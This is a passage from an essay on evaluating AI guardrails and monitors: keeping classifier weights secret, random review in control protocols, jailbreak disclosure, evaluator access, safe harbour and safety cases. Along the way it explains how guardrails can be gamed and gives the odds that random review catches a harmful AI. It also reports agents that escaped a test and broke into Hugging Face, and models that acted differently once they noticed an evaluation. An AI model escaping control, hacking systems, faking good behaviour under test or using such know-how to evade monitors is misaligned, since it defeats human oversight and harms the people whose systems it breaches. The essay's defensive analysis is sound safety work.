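Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI developers from this history in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They discuss openness in AI generally, not monitors in particular. They concede that hiding a good design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because designers become overconfident and outsiders can't report mistakes they can't see.

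They also want developers to publish a threat model complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new attack can look up whether the system is meant to resist it. They argue that AI developers do less of this than security engineers, often listing a few things that are out of scope but seldom fully describing what they don't promise. A company could publish such a statement about its guardrail at almost no risk, and it would have been useful in the dispute over Fable 5.

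The argument that many reviewers will find the flaws is less certain, because publishing a design also helps attackers. Suppose reviewers would find a guardrail's flaw at an average rate of a per year and attackers at a rate of b. If both search at random, the reviewers find it first with probability a/(a + b). For a secret design with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that probability is 67%. If publication raises a to 2 and b to 0.5, it rises to 80%, but if a rises only to 0.4 with the same increase in b, it falls to 44%.

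These rates are invented, but the comparison shows that openness helps only if enough capable people review the design. AES had enough reviewers because cryptographers build careers on breaking well-known ciphers. Someone also has to fix the flaws they find. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's similar warning that openness helps open-source software only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

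Hall and colleagues admit that AI has an important problem with no good equivalent in ordinary security. Developers train a system to score well on a measure that stands in for what they want, and anyone who knows the measure can game it. For example, a person who knows exactly how a guardrail scores a request can reword the request until the score is low enough, without changing its meaning. A good cipher, by contrast, encrypts just as well after its design is published.

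### What could serve as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because the key stays secret even when the designer publishes everything else. Users can replace the key instantly, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. No part of a classifier has both properties. The table gives rough estimates of how easily an operator could replace various secrets after a leak.

| Secret | Time to replace it | What the attacker still knows afterwards |
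|---|---|---|
| Which actions a person will review, if chosen at random | None, because each choice is new | The share of actions reviewed |
| How many blocked requests lead to a closed account | Minutes | The range of sensible limits |
| The classifier's threshold | Minutes, but it changes how many harmless requests are blocked | How the classifier scores requests |
| The classifier's weights (its internal settings) | Days or weeks of retraining | Blind spots that the new classifier shares |
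| Private test questions | Weeks or months of expert work | The subjects and style of the questions |
| The general design | Months or years | Most of what matters |
| A dangerous finding, such as a working recipe | Impossible | Everything |

Retraining a classifier is the closest equivalent to changing a cryptographic key. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of learning about the bypass. But a classifier trained on much the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so studying the old one helps an attacker get past the new one.

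An operator could also train several classifiers and pick one at random for each request. With 16 classifiers, the choice is a secret of only four bits, compared with 128 or more for an AES key. An attack that works on just one of the 16 has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If an attack works on all of them, the attacker doesn't need to know which one was picked.

Random review is the closest equivalent of a cryptographic key, and it suits control protocols. Suppose people check a fresh random 5% of an AI system's actions each time and recognise every harmful action they check. Even with a full description of the procedure, the system can't predict which actions they will check. If it takes 20 harmful actions, the chance that they catch at least one is 64%. If a single action can do the damage, the chance is only 5%, and the operator needs some other protection.

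### Practising in private

The strongest practical argument for keeping a guardrail's weights secret is that an attacker who has them can test attacks without the operator seeing. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets through, and the operator closes an account after 20 attempts. Without the weights, an attacker has an 18% chance of success with one account and a 63% chance with five. An attacker with the weights can try 1,000 variations offline, almost certainly find at least one that works, and send only that one, so the operator sees no failed attempts.

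This advantage shrinks if the attacker can learn about the classifier by querying it. The MIFARE researchers reconstructed a cipher that way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have used ordinary access to AI models to work out their characteristics and extract their training data. Query limits slow this down but don't help if somebody steals the weights, so a company still has to know how well its guardrail would hold up after a theft.

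A red team could measure how much a guardrail's protection depends on keeping its weights secret by attacking it twice, once with the weights and once without. If experts need 40 hours to break it without the weights and 30 with them, little of the protection depends on secrecy, but if they need only one hour with them, most of it does, and the company should guard the weights accordingly. The company could publish both figures without publishing the weights.

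Keeping the monitor secret achieves much less when the model's own weights are public, because people can run the model on their own computers without the monitor.

### Dangerous findings and delayed publication

Some test results are dangerous to publish. It is reasonable to keep a working jailbreak confidential, under terms like those in OpenAI's bounties, and to withhold a method for attacking ciphers that are still in use.

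Security researchers usually handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the developer time to repair it, and then publishes. Hall and colleagues say that publishing everything immediately worries many people because attackers may act before a repair exists. They also report that security researchers widely believe flaws should eventually become public, partly so that other designers can avoid them.

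They caution against copying this procedure unchanged for AI, because it is less clear whom a flaw affects. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of them. Delaying publication also helps only if someone can fix the flaw in that time. A company can update a guardrail on its own servers, but it can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it may be right never to publish the working text.

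*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to explain what they measured and how, why the method suits the purpose, and what conditions the results apply to. A red team can normally explain all of this without publishing any harmful prompts.

### How much access evaluators need

A company can take a middle course between full publication and full secrecy by giving selected evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) describes three levels of access, ranging from querying the model with little information about it to inspecting its internals with comprehensive information. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it also creates security risks. The EU's code of practice for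 general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as the paper points out, doesn't define the term.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps by training small neural networks as auditors and varying how far each auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer who had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see.

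So an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. But Goyal and colleagues did not include a search for jailbreaks, and most of the models they audited were small classifiers they had trained themselves. In the retests of image defences, outsiders found the flaws so quickly because they had full access. Until somebody runs a similar comparison on guardrails, it is safer to assume that access matters.

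A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can reduce the conflict by letting an evaluator test a company's model without either seeing the other's secrets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an institute that develops AI audits, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from training its model on them, which matters because they would be slow to replace.

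### Who controls the report

Access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what evaluators may say. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, which was the most important piece of evidence, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

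In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as an employee. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, responded with conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), these included the same access as the company's own assessors, direct communication with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

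The companies publicly promised evaluators independence, but in private talks both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

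The fear is reasonable, and barring evaluators from working for two companies at once would address it fairly directly. But it would also stop any one team from comparing the two companies' guardrails, and there are few teams. Control over the report is harder to justify. Another person told Reuters that the information companies consider secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a model's risk.

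The positions had changed by mid-October. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. This concession is useful because it lets readers know that something is missing. Both companies still choose their own evaluators.

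Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs that they might escape human control, warned in May that outsiders may soon find it hard to verify safety claims without deeper access. As an evaluator, Apollo has an interest in saying so, but its warning is consistent with what has happened with control protocols, where a test may require inspecting the model's internal computations.

### Government tests

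Laws are beginning to require some outside checks. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. California's law relies more on companies to design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports California's approach but says the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The Illinois auditors will learn how well guardrails work only if they attack them. Otherwise, they could confirm that a company followed its written procedures without learning whether anyone can get past the classifier.

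The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. The government has good reason to hide individual test questions, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but it has much less reason to hide the rules for deciding who gets tested and what happens next.

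Government testers also need independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report to it informally. If the public can't see the rules or the results, it can't tell whether such contact affects a test.

### Safe harbour for uninvited testers

Vetted access excludes people a company doesn't want to invite, including some of its best critics. They can still test a public chatbot, but the terms of service may forbid it. Hall and colleagues add that developers have told some AI researchers to remove parts of their findings.

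A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue researchers who follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not close the researchers' accounts. The paper also argued that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

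The technical promise conflicts with one of the best defences a hosted guardrail has, which is closing accounts after repeated attacks. This shuts out honest testers as well as criminals, but exempting anyone who claims to be a researcher would exempt criminals too. As a sensible compromise, an outside body could register testers, and the company would keep their accounts open while still watching them. Dangerous answers could go to a grader instead of the tester. Registration would not suit people who want to test a guardrail without warning the company, and they are the testers most likely to see what an ordinary user sees.

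Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise of protection that companies can adopt, which covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards. HackerOne says that a company may not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that participating companies also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

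The promise binds only companies that adopt it. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities they find, but requires them to notify it first so that it can coordinate the timing. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told Johnson that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Getting a chatbot to give harmful advice may not involve breaking into a computer in the ordinary sense.

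*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law, from seven states. None penalises researchers or contains a safe harbour for those who use AI models in authorised security work. Disclose.io infers that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse requests for help with such work. Connecticut's law comes closest to helping, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. The developer may still treat such a test as misuse and block it.

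## Safety cases that combine the evidence

A company about to release a model may have a red team's report, an unclaimed bounty and a plan for dealing with new jailbreaks. It still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and nothing in that evidence shows how to weigh one piece against another. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have a similar problem, and regulators often require them to write a safety case, a document that sets out the whole argument from the evidence to the decision.

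### The parts of a safety case

Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries. The evidence is a test in which the bridge held 60 tonnes without damage. Alone, the test shows only that the bridge held 60 tonnes on one day, so the engineer also needs an argument. The argument is that the extra 20 tonnes allow for any corrosion before the next inspection, which assumes that the bridge corrodes no faster than others of its kind. A known objection is that two lorries might cross at once, which the engineer has to answer, perhaps by adding traffic lights.

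*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state the conditions under which it applies. A safety case also starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. A developer who releases a model because testers found nothing wrong is instead assuming that the model is safe unless someone shows it isn't.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that companies that simply followed design rules were thinking hard enough about safety. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little data on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one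 is very hard to write or review.

For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case meant to show that a model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, establishing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the case has to rely mostly on argument.

The simplest argument is that a model is not capable of serious harm, so its guardrail hardly matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes this from the case needed for a model with dangerous capabilities, where the developer has to show that safeguards prevent their misuse.

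### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The case's main claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm by more than a threshold. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards are classifiers, identity checks, bans, daily repairs and training the assistant to refuse harmful requests.

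First, experts write a representative set of harmful requests and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the guarded model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered within a given time.

Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks and open new accounts. Suppose a red-teamer gets 12 requests answered in 18 hours and incurs two bans, and a new account takes 15 hours to obtain. The curve then shows 48 hours (18 + 2 × 15), or four hours per request. These figures and those in the worked example that follows are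 invented.

The developer next puts the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected harm per year is

a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The chance of success depends on how long the novice keeps trying. The model assumes that safeguards cost novices time and otherwise change nothing. If a novice makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

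chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

In the invented example, a novice can use three answers a day, and the safeguards add 12 hours to the time needed to get them. At six hours of work a day, that is two extra days, so every attempt takes three times as long. A nine-month attempt gets only as far as a three-month attempt would with an unguarded assistant. The table shows the effect on 100 attempts a year.

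| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.025 | 0.82 | 0.075 |

The assistant would add about 0.8 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.05, or one every 20 years, with them. If the threshold corresponds to 0.1 additional successes a year, the developer can release the assistant.

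The risk can rise after release, when many more people look for and share jailbreaks. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and lets it search for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. The developer also promises to act within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, by restricting access to the assistant if necessary.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt then progress faster but still need time to finish. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold.

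### The weakest steps

The weakest inputs are the number of attempts, the damage and how long novices persist, which nobody can measure and experts have to estimate. Only E(r) comes directly from attacking the safeguards. If the experts have underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of three, the added risk in the invented example rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and exceeds the threshold, even though the red team's results are the same. For several claims, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment".

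Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its six assumptions are false. One of these is presumably that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, since it might also give a novice ideas or confidence. They compensate by choosing assumptions and estimates that overstate the risk. This is sensible, but experts who have overlooked something can't know how far to overstate the risk.

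Extending the red team's curve from hours to months is also risky. A straight line is right only if the two-hundredth answer takes as much work as the first, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak can get later answers with almost no work. In Anthropic's public demo, for example, all the complete successes came in the last two days. If a novice needs 48 hours to find a universal jailbreak and can use it from then on, a nine-month attempt loses only eight working days. The expected number of successes then rises most of the way back to 0.82.

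The developer relies on daily repairs to prevent this, so it has to notice the jailbreak. The promised month begins when the developer identifies the problem, whereas the simulated three months begin when the jailbreak appears. That leaves two months to notice it, which may not be enough if the people who found it keep it secret. The case also relies on the developer's own policies as evidence that it will restrict access, which could mean withdrawing a profitable product. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make for harms that need few requests or happen within days.

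The example follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from using the system at all and those that maintain the other safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of their effectiveness, and have third parties either produce it or assess it.
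4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

These steps specify what a developer should produce but not how good the safeguards have to be, so two developers could follow them all and reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also notes that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release, which are important parts of Clymer and colleagues' example.

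Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. AI developers mostly test a finished model and argue from the results. The criticism is fair, but AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model safe than aircraft engineers know about wing design. For now, AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on tests than aircraft safety cases do.

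### How a safety case differs from a security reduction

A safety case resembles a security reduction because both replace doubt about a complicated system with doubt about stated assumptions that people can examine. In a reduction, a theorem connects the assumption to the conclusion, whereas each step of a safety case depends on somebody's judgement that the evidence is good enough, which no proof checker can verify. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case template for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without any argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

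A good reduction also includes a measure of how much security it loses, but the doubts in a safety case can add up without anyone calculating the total. Clymer and colleagues' example has ten basic claims that rest on evidence or judgement. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. The assistant might still be safe if one claim were false, because many of the estimates are pessimistic, but the argument would have a gap.

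The assumptions in a safety case also get less scrutiny than a cipher such as AES. An estimate of how many novices will attempt a particular crime may appear in only one company's confidential document, and few people would build a career on refuting it. Writing the assumptions down still helps, because when somebody finds a new jailbreak, a reader can trace which claims it undermines much more easily than with separate test reports.

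A safety case for a control protocol needs different evidence. Evaluators generally get it by having a team play the untrustworthy model and try to defeat the protocol.

### Layers that share a weakness

Many safety cases rely on several layers of protection. Suppose a guardrail has two classifiers and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates to conclude that 1% get past both is correct only if the requests that fool the first classifier are no more likely than others to fool the second.

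If two classifiers each miss 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests and their errors are independent, 10 requests get past both. If the second classifier misses half of the requests that the first one missed, 50 do. If both miss the same 100, the second classifier adds nothing, and the failure rate is 10%, ten times the 1% in a safety case that assumes independence. With three layers that each miss 10%, multiplying the rates gives 0.1%, but the true rate could be 100 times higher if all three miss the same requests.

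The combined miss rate of two layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the requests the first missed. Testing the second layer separately can't provide that second rate. Classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same requests, and attackers look for requests that both layers miss.

Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing refusal training and the classifiers together. The system also bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, but an attack that looks innocent to the classifiers will usually escape a ban too. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore count much of the same protection twice. The example avoids this by adding time for bans to a red-teamer's total only when that person's own attacks would have triggered them.

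Developers can reduce the overlap in what the layers miss by making the layers less alike. For example, one monitor could read the text while another reads the model's internal computations. Cryptographers combine schemes with different mathematical foundations for the same reason. Evaluators still need to test the layers together to measure how often both miss the same attack. This test needs many attacks, because if the first layer misses 10 of 1,000, evaluators have only those 10 on which to judge the second.

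### Evidence that expires

A guardrail can change much more often than a bridge. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks, so within a day the red team's results apply to an older version of the system. Most updates should strengthen the guardrail, but some may open new gaps. If a developer updated monthly instead, and each update had an independent 5% chance of opening a serious gap, the chance of at least one serious gap in a year would be 46%.

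Different changes affect different parts of the case. The table gives some examples.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains a classifier | Red-team and bounty results |
| The developer makes the model more capable | Estimates of what attackers could achieve with it, and of how fast the developer must respond |
| The company offers the model on another platform with different safeguards | Tests of the whole set of safeguards on that platform |
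| Attackers get much better AI tools | Estimates of how long it takes to get past the safeguards |

To address the third change, the governance centre's report recommends that companies report on each major form in which they offer a model, rather than once per model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared an underlying model but needed separate cases because their safeguards differed.

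Evidence can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that parts of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier. In the uplift model, this could raise the chance of success with and without the assistant, so the developer would have to estimate both again.

One claim in the 2025 example, that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, already needs new evidence. One reason given for it was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The UK institute has since recorded tests in which a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. These tests don't show that models would help novices cause harm, but a developer can't reuse the 2025 judgement without checking it against current models.

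A safety case can specify in advance when it will expire. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and for some additional training, and requires a new case once the model exceeds those allowances. Developers could do the same for monitors by listing which updates would require a full retest and which would need only a shorter test.

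### Who judges the case

Safety engineers call safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". The danger is greatest when the same company writes the case, judges it and profits from the release. Clymer and colleagues say that red-teamers should not own shares in the developer, since they might try less hard. The same rule would make sense for the experts who estimate the number of attempts, because a slightly lower figure can bring the estimated risk under the threshold.

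Buhl and colleagues recommend that one group write the case, another review it and a third make the decision. A company can assign these roles to separate teams, but they all answer to the same management. The AI Security Institute therefore suggests sharing the case with third parties for criticism and publishing a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary. Companies have published some of this material. A forum post titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline of their biological safeguards and decent evidence for them, but not a full safety case.

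In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

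Three bills pending in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, including before internal use |
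| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most independence from developers, because the government would employ them. But the same government would decide whether to block the model, and the Fable 5 dispute showed how hard it is for outsiders to assess such a decision when the evidence stays private. Independent organisations could give a second opinion, but if developers choose and pay them, they have the same conflict of interest as a hired red team. Under any of the bills, evaluators could do more than check the developer's reasoning if they were able to attack the safeguards themselves and publish which claims in the safety case failed.

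Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, which means mid-2028 at the earliest. Illinois's required audits will also begin in 2028, so until then the companies will largely decide who reviews their safety cases.
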